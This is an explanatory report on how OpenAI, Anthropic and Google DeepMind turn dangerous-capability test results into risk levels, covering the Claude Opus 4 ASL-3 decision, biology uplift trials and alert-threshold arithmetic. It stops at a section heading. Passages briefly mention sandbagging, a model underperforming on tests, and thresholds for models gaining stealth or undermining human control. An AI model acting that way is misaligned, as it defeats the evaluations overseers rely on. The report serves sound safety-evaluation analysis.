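# How AI companies judge catastrophic risk levels from benchmark results

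## How AI companies turn test results into risk levels

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They look mainly for abilities that could contribute to very large-scale harm: helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and automating AI research. The company uses the results to assign the model a risk level, which determines how heavily the company must guard the model against misuse and theft and, in the extreme case, whether it may continue developing the model.

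AI companies write their own rules for turning test results into risk levels. They publish these rules in frontier safety frameworks, which link a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025); Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, uses Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Its threshold is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

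### From a scenario to a safeguard

AI companies start with a scenario of harm, which they call a threat model. In OpenAI's threat model for biological and chemical weapons, for example, someone with basic technical training but no specialist knowledge uses a model to make a known biological or chemical agent, and terrorist attacks with such agents become more likely and more frequent. From this scenario OpenAI derives a capability threshold, a description in words of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. A model crosses this threshold when it can give such a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. The comparison matters because the companies care about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other tools such as a search engine.

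Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people build biological weapons without helping them do it, so OpenAI uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. Specialists wrote OpenAI's biology questions to follow the five stages of making a weapon: having the idea, then acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. The questions cover skills such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. For each automated benchmark, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that it treats as a sign, though not proof, that a model may meet the capability threshold.

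OpenAI staff compile the scores, and note anything odd about them, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior people from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may include laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. If every score falls short of its pass mark, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold, but it doesn't have to. The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final determination, a formal decision that the model does, does not, or may meet a capability threshold.

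Once OpenAI determines that a model has crossed the biology threshold just described, it must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. It must also have defences against misuse in place before outsiders get access. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, and restricting its riskier abilities to vetted users.

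### The levels in late 2026

OpenAI uses two risk levels, High and Critical. High applies to abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical to abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's guideline for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. The framework dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on rules for the training stage, but it still applied the 2025 definitions to new models. The legal document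 sorts models into three numbered tiers, but for biology and hacking, tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy paired levels of ability with numbered sets of required protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and that the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in mid-2025 still worked this way. Anthropic could release a model under the ASL-2 standard if the model was far enough from every capability threshold. If the model had passed one, it needed the stricter ASL-3 protections. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has used the ASL labels only for protections that already exist. The policy now has four named thresholds instead. For each one, it lists the measures Anthropic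 plans to take whatever its rivals do, and the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take but does not promise to follow alone.

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below critical levels to warn that a model is approaching one.

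| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** meaningful help for novices in making known agents. **Critical:** helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or making an agent from start to finish without people | **Non-novel weapons:** significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. **Novel weapons:** standing in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | **Tracked:** uplift for actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm. **Critical:** uplift for the same actors, with extra harm on a severe scale. Both also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
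| Hacking | **High:** removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. **Critical:** finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or running new kinds of attack from a goal alone | No separate threshold | **Critical:** enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | **High:** worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** fully automated AI research | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation | **Critical:** use of the model has pushed AI progress well above historical rates, or the model can do the whole job of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
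| Models acting against their developers | No level; a subject of research | Models that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | **Tracked:** enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control |

Google has one more critical level, for large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and calls it exploratory.

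The companies' shared terms are sometimes misleading. Google's "critical" level for biological weapons concerns actors with modest resources, which puts it closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's even if both companies agree on what it can do.

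### Who recommends and who decides

Only OpenAI describes a standing committee that makes recommendations, the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may act without the group, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

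Anthropic bases the decision on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, with separate analyses in between when a newly released model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Internal specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

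Google's text is the least specific. It assigns release approval to "the appropriate governance function" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but does not identify who decides.

### What a model can do and what risk remains

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do without safeguards. Companies separately assess the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI has a Safeguards Report to go with its Capabilities Report, Google calls the two steps inherent and residual risk assessment, and Anthropic analyses the remaining risk for each threat in its Risk Reports. A model can reach a high capability threshold and still have a low enough remaining risk to be released. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI assigned its first Critical rating, to GPT-6 Astra for hacking, and also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

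OpenAI once tried to measure the risk that remained after safeguards by repeating the capability tests with those safeguards on, but it dropped the method in 2025 as flawed. A model's refusal to answer a test question is little evidence of how it would respond to an attacker who spends a week looking for a way around the refusal.

Remaining risk also depends on things outside the model. Google considers what other public models can do, reasoning that another capable model adds little danger if similar ones are already available with few protections. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Trust for any decision that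 relies heavily on this kind of argument. This seems sensible, because the argument can make a model acceptable even if no one has made it safer.

### Why a score is uncertain

Suppose a biology benchmark has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, and a model gets 62 right. Those questions are a sample of the many the test's writers could have asked, and another hundred would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians estimate this variation with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 52 to 72.

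The pass mark lies well inside that interval, so the score alone does not show whether the model's underlying success rate is above 60 percent. A model with a true rate of 58 percent would reach the pass mark on nearly two in five such tests, and one with a true rate of 65 percent would miss it on about one in eight. Longer tests narrow the margin slowly. Shrinking it from about ten points to two would take about 2,300 questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them depend on the same laboratory technique, the real uncertainty is larger.

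Other errors do not shrink as the test grows. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through good instructions, suitable tools and repeated attempts. When elicitation is weak, the score is too low. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records a 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. It also allows for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than in real use, by finding a test method that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautiously high score.

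Refusals lower scores too, because a model trained to be careful may decline questions it could have answered. Say it refuses 20 questions out of 100 and gets 50 of the other 80 right. Its raw score is 50%, which is below a pass mark of 60%, but it would have scored about 62.5% without refusals if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

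Contamination can inflate a score, because a model that saw a test's answers in its training data can answer from memory. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them or shows the limits of their ability. Two models can both score 100 percent and differ greatly in skill. Saturation matters most when a company tries to rule out a capability threshold, which means showing with enough confidence that a model does not meet it, because the simplest way to do this is to point to a test the model fails. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research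 was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Why the last step cannot be automatic

Even if a company solved all of this and had an endless supply of fresh questions, which the model answered at its full ability, the score would measure only how well the model answers questions about biology. OpenAI's threshold concerns whether the model would enable a novice to make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. That also depends on the novice's manual skill, access to materials and persistence, and on whether correct answers change what they do in the laboratory. If novices mostly fail because they lack manual skill, a high score overstates the danger, but a middling score could understate it if the model is strong on the one step where novices usually get stuck. Laboratory studies come closer to measuring the model's effect on a novice's chances of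 making a weapon, but they still measure it only indirectly.

Some thresholds are even harder to measure with a set of questions. Google's level for accelerated AI research depends on whether progress has actually sped up, so its assessors may look at the company's own pace of work as well as test results. Anthropic revised its equivalent threshold in July 2026 and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

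All three companies admit that this leaves some decisions to judgment. OpenAI describes making a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, and Google describes "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. When the evidence is inconclusive, a company still has to choose whether to risk overstating or understating the danger. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even with no direct evidence that the model had reached it.

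## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: acting because a threshold could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 together but under different protections. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline protections that had covered all its earlier models. It applied the stricter ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, the more capable model, although it had not determined that the model needed them.

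The capability threshold was similar to Anthropic's current one for non-novel weapons, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it by giving significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic measured that help against the tools available in 2023. Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology, where it considered the consequences most serious, and relied on outside partners for the rest.

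### Claude Sonnet 3.7, three months earlier

Anthropic had asked the same question about Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and decided that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the testing report released with the model, gives the reasons.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside contractors averaged 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it. Anthropic's own staff averaged 27 percent without it and 57 percent with it, so in both groups the average score was about 2.1 times as high with the model.

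Anthropic had decided that an average score of 80 percent in the assisted group would indicate that the model had crossed the threshold, and that an average below 50 percent would suggest that several key steps were wrong. It had also estimated that in a realistic trial, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was below 2.8 times, but its average scores were between 50 and 80 percent.

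Other results were also ambiguous. One participant who used the model scored 91 percent. The model scored 69.7 percent on a long virology task, for which Anthropic had decided that a score below 50 percent would rule the threshold out and one above 80 percent would rule it in. Anthropic gave most weight to the remaining errors. Every plan, including the best, contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality, and Deloitte's experts found similar mistakes when they questioned the model. The team that ran the tests exchanged several rounds of comments with a second team whose job was to criticise its work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then kept the model under ASL-2. Anthropic also warned that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

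After that launch, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required, and it expected the first version to need a lot of fixing. Opus 4's scores were therefore not the only reason for its safeguards. This makes it less likely that anyone distorted the results to avoid the safeguards, but it also makes the case a weaker test of how Anthropic would behave if it were unprepared.

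### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic repeated the planning trial for the new models, giving groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors up to two days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports average scores of 25 percent for the group with only the internet, 42 percent for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for the group with Opus 4. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

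| Test | Marks fixed in advance | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score as a multiple of the internet-only group's | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
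| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". A company that treated the limit as a rule could have declared the model safe enough for ASL-2.

The size of the trial supports that reading. The system card gives the two averages as 25 ± 13 and 63 ± 13. If those margins are standard deviations among about nine people per group, a 95 percent interval for the ratio of the averages runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are margins of error on the averages, the interval is wider. The marking was also unstable. When Deloitte revised its marking scheme, Sonnet 3.7's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, a shift about twice the distance between Opus 4's result and the limit.

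The limits are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, noted that Anthropic did not explain where 2.8 and 5 came from or publish the marking scheme. They also noticed that five times a baseline of 25 percent is 125 percent. If 100 percent was the top score, no group could have reached the upper limit. Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which may be the previous round's 80 percent average under another name. Opus 4's group was well short of that too.

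Deloitte's experts spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. Several outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tried before. Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and every participant in the planning trial again made at least one critical error.

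The long virology tasks required the model to design a procedure and write the laboratory instructions for it, using software tools over many linked steps. Both scores count success over five attempts. Opus 4 passed the 80 percent mark on one task and scored in the undecided zone on the other. The remaining tests contributed little. Opus 4 did no better than earlier models on the weapons questions, but Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so Anthropic treated that benchmark as saturated.

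Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 shows how much it relied on judgment. Sonnet 4 also scored in the undecided zone on both virology tasks, but Anthropic ruled the threshold out for it. The company based this on the model's lower uplift and on Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. But participants in the Sonnet 4 trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

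For the formal decision, the testing team compiled the highest scores that any version of each model had reached during training, since some versions did better than the final one in particular fields. Its report went to the same reviewers and decision-makers as the one on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act "as though" a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models might not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk.

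### Ruling out the level above

The policy also required Anthropic to check that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. A model would need that level if it could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources and their own experts, for instance in designing new weapons. Anthropic said it could confidently rule this out.

Its evidence had three parts. The first was a set of questions about unusual problems in engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. The second was six computing tasks related to analyzing and designing pathogens. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four of them. On the other two, a substantial share of answers scored above the lower mark, though models could do well on some tasks by finding published answers instead of working them out. Third, a specialist in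 bioengineering and biosecurity questioned Opus 4 for two days and found some useful help in at least one place but no overall improvement on Sonnet 3.7.

Much of this case is a comparison with the previous model, which Anthropic had already judged to be far from the threshold. Such an argument can hold at each release and still fail over a series of them, because small improvements can add up to cross the threshold even if each model is only slightly better than the last. Anthropic saw this danger in the engineering questions, which had no clear pass mark, and declined to treat them as strong evidence.

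The conclusion may well have been right, since helping a team of experts is much harder than helping a novice. But one specialist working for two days is weak evidence for a confident finding, and Anthropic described its work on this threat as preliminary.

### When a small probability is enough

A simple calculation shows why it can make sense to act on a danger that one merely cannot rule out. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability. The company can make two mistakes. If it leaves a dangerous model under weak safeguards, the loss is H. If it puts strong safeguards on a model that did not need them, the loss is C. Without the strong safeguards the expected loss is pH, and with them it is (1 − p)C. The safeguards are the better choice when

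pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the company should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. If it is 100 times as bad, the company should act at about 1 percent. A company that waits until the probability passes 50 percent treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is hard to defend when one of them could contribute to a pandemic.

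Ruling out a threshold then means bringing p below C/(C + H). A model can fail that standard and still very probably be harmless. If p is 5 percent, 19 out of 20 precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, but taking them can still be a good policy.

The formula is hard to use because someone has to estimate all three numbers. H depends on how many people would try to build a weapon, how often the model would turn a failure into a success, and how many people would die. C includes computing costs, engineers' time and the work lost when biologists' questions go unanswered. The formula also assumes that safeguards remove the whole danger. If they prevent only a fraction f of the harm, the probability at which to act becomes C/(C + fH). If H is 20 times C and safeguards prevent half the harm, that probability rises from about 5 percent to about 9 percent.

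The probability is the hardest of the three to estimate. Anthropic measured a score of 2.53 times the baseline on written plans, but no formula converts that into the chance that a novice could make a weapon. The company said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. From the same results, one careful person could put p at 2 percent and another at 20 percent, and if H is 20 times C, they would reach opposite decisions.

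Convenience could therefore influence the decision. The ASL-3 safeguards were nearly ready when Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4, so C was fairly low. C was much higher for ASL-4, because Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for that level, and acting as though the model needed them would probably have meant holding back its release. This difference is a reason to ask for stronger evidence about ASL-4, though it doesn't show that Anthropic judged that level wrongly.

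### Accountability and the burden on users

Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's duties did not depend on declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Once it failed to show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check the model against the level above, just as if it had found a crossing. If it could not have put the safeguards in place, it would have had to find equivalent temporary measures or, failing that, withdraw the model. These rules partly address the worry that a company could escape its duties by never saying that a model has crossed a threshold.

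The objection still has some force. Anthropic called its decision provisional and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model, but Anthropic itself would judge that testing. A company can also change the safeguards themselves, as Anthropic did when it loosened one of its ASL-3 security rules shortly before the release. Outsiders also learn less from an inconclusive finding. A finding that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon would have given other developers a reason to guard models of similar ability, whereas "we cannot rule it out" is easier to ignore. OpenAI nevertheless made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent two months later.

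The other objection is that caution based on weak evidence burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests companies were using provided only weak evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they found the precaution largely justified, because the tests left the danger plausible.

The burden depends on the safeguards. The main addition for Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic meant them to block help with many steps of making a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. It admitted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions, and reported that the classifiers added a "moderate" amount to computing costs. Users with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

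These choices reduce C, which justifies acting at a lower probability, but biologists still bear nearly all of the inconvenience. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. A large laboratory can meet those conditions more easily than a student or a small research group.

The part of ASL-3 that protects the model's weights is easy to justify even if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is low. It barely affects ordinary users, and a company cannot take back a stolen model, whereas it can add a missing classifier later.

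### Novices in a laboratory

All of the tests on Opus 4 were done on paper or on a computer. The evidence that AI helps novices with this kind of work has since become stronger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had expert scores, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

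The evaluation group METR (2026) recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that nobody knew how much this would help a novice with physical laboratory tasks. The nonprofit Active Site set out to measure this in a randomised trial, the largest of its kind, with funding from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

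In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other group of 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not the method, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

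On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked.

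So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the lower rates that occurred, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Their forecasts averaged 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

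Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is just below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable in a realistic trial. The statistical model therefore gives at most a 2.5 percent chance that the true figure is above 2.8, which is less than the 5 percent in the example above. If 2.8 is the right limit and this trial is the right measure, the result comes close to ruling out that the AI models of mid-2025 had reached the threshold.

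Neither condition is certain to hold. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it arrived at 2.8. The trial covered separate laboratory tasks and provided the materials and equipment, which real attackers would have to obtain themselves. But attackers could also work for longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than paid students. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a worst-case estimate. The results also came out nine months after Anthropic had to decide, so a trial like this can check a company's judgment later but can hardly replace it at release.

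Although this result nearly shows that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, it may be weak evidence about later models, because the effect may have been small partly due to bad advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better models would change little, however, if novices failed because hands-on skill is hard to learn from text. There is some evidence for this explanation too, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

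## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds: acting before a critical level is reached

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level to get a warning while it can still prepare. Anthropic had similar notice before Claude Opus 4, because its tests of an earlier model had suggested that the next one might need stronger safeguards, so it had them nearly ready.

### How the method works

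Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind starts from scenarios of severe harm. It defines a critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause such harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the work behind the critical level for hacking. Staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two specialists per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the staff estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably take over.

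Because the level concerns the cost of a whole attack, a model can be very good at parts of an attack and still not reach the level. If the model eliminated the cost of phases that make up 30 percent of an attacker's budget, the attack would still cost 70 percent as much as before.

Google then builds tests for these abilities, called early warning evaluations. For hacking, it worked with an outside partner to write 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, on reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google sets the alert threshold on tests like these, and the threshold can also take into account experts' assessments and other information.

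Finally, Google has to test often enough to catch a model before it reaches the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the two thresholds a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan. If Google cannot rule out that the model has reached the critical level, it adds safeguards, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A model that has reached the critical level also needs a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards reduce the severe risk to an acceptable level.

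### From fixed intervals to a flexible schedule

In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google expressed the margin in numbers. It aimed to test its models each time their effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training after a model's main training run. Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, its training data, the computing power used to train it and improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that achieves the same performance with half the computing power doubles the effective compute of a training run that uses the same computing power as before. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

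Google wanted tests that it was confident would trigger an alert before a model came within either distance of a critical level. If a model would reach that level at 600 units of effective compute, the alert has to go off by 100 units. A model tested at 99 units might not trigger it, and the next test, after a sixfold increase, would come at 594 units. The alert would go off then, just below the critical level. A margin exactly as wide as the gap between tests therefore guarantees a warning, but in the worst case leaves almost no time to act.

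In version 2, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind introduced the term "alert threshold" and promised to test models regularly rather than at fixed intervals. In version 3, published that September, Google DeepMind (2025) added the critical level for manipulation. It also put less weight on a model's ability in isolation and more on the additional harm the model might cause in the real world.

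In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels and sets no fixed interval. It fully assesses a new model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip this for small, low-risk releases to trusted testers. It fully assesses a later version only if the model's abilities have grown materially and the growth could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google checks for such growth with general benchmarks and sometimes with lighter versions of the early warning tests. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

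Version 3.1 also introduced the two tracked capability levels, one for weapons and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. The second has almost the same wording as a critical level that Google had been trialing, called "instrumental reasoning level 1". Google had attached no explicit rule for accepting risk to the trial version, so moving it down a tier did not necessarily loosen the policy. When a model reaches the tracked level, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally. Google defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so a model can reach a tracked level without first setting off an alert.

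### The arithmetic of the margin

Google sets each alert threshold based partly on a forecast of how fast models will improve. Anthropic went further in 2026, when it declared a threshold met on the strength of a forecast. METR publishes the best-known measure of how fast models are improving. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

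If ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8 times, in three months and 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2 times, in six. To be sure of a warning, a company that tests every t months has to set its alert threshold A below the critical level L by at least that factor:

A = L / 2^(t/d)

Google does not define its levels by task length, but suppose that one of them corresponded to tasks of 40 hours. The alert threshold would then have to be no higher than this:

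| Ability doubles every | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 30 hours | 22 hours |
| 3.6 months | 22 hours | 13 hours |
| 1.8 months | 13 hours | 4 hours |

If a company tests half as often, it must lower its alert threshold by the same amount as if progress had doubled in speed. Otherwise, a model can pass the critical level before any test triggers the alert. For example, suppose a company tests every three months with the alert set at 22 hours, and the doubling time falls from 3.6 to 1.8 months. A model that scores just below the alert threshold at one test would pass the critical level of 40 hours about six weeks later, halfway to the next test.

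The company also needs time to prepare safeguards. If this takes r months, the exponent becomes (t + r)/d. With tests every three months, two months of preparation and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert threshold drops from 22 hours to about 15. The threshold should be lower still if the tests understate the model's ability.

These figures fit poorly with Google's phrase "marginally earlier". At METR's rate, an alert threshold has to be set at 56 percent of the critical level if tests run every three months, and at 31 percent if they run every six months, before any allowance for preparation or error.

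### Why a smooth trend may mislead

METR's trend describes how the best models perform on mostly software tasks. Hacking ability may follow it fairly closely, but there is less reason to expect that of laboratory biology or persuasion. Even within one field, individual abilities can appear suddenly. Google uses 11 challenges to test whether a model understands its own situation and can exploit it. In one, the model has to notice that a setting limits the length of its answers and change it. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released only three months after Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently.

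Sudden gains are especially likely when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If an attack has ten independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time completes the whole attack about 3 percent of the time (0.7^10). At 80 percent per step it completes about 11 percent of attacks, and at 90 percent about 35 percent. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a steep rise, even though the model's success rate on each step had improved steadily. Testing single steps gives earlier warning, but a company then has to work out how success on single steps translates into success on whole attacks.

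### Hacking: an alert that has stayed on

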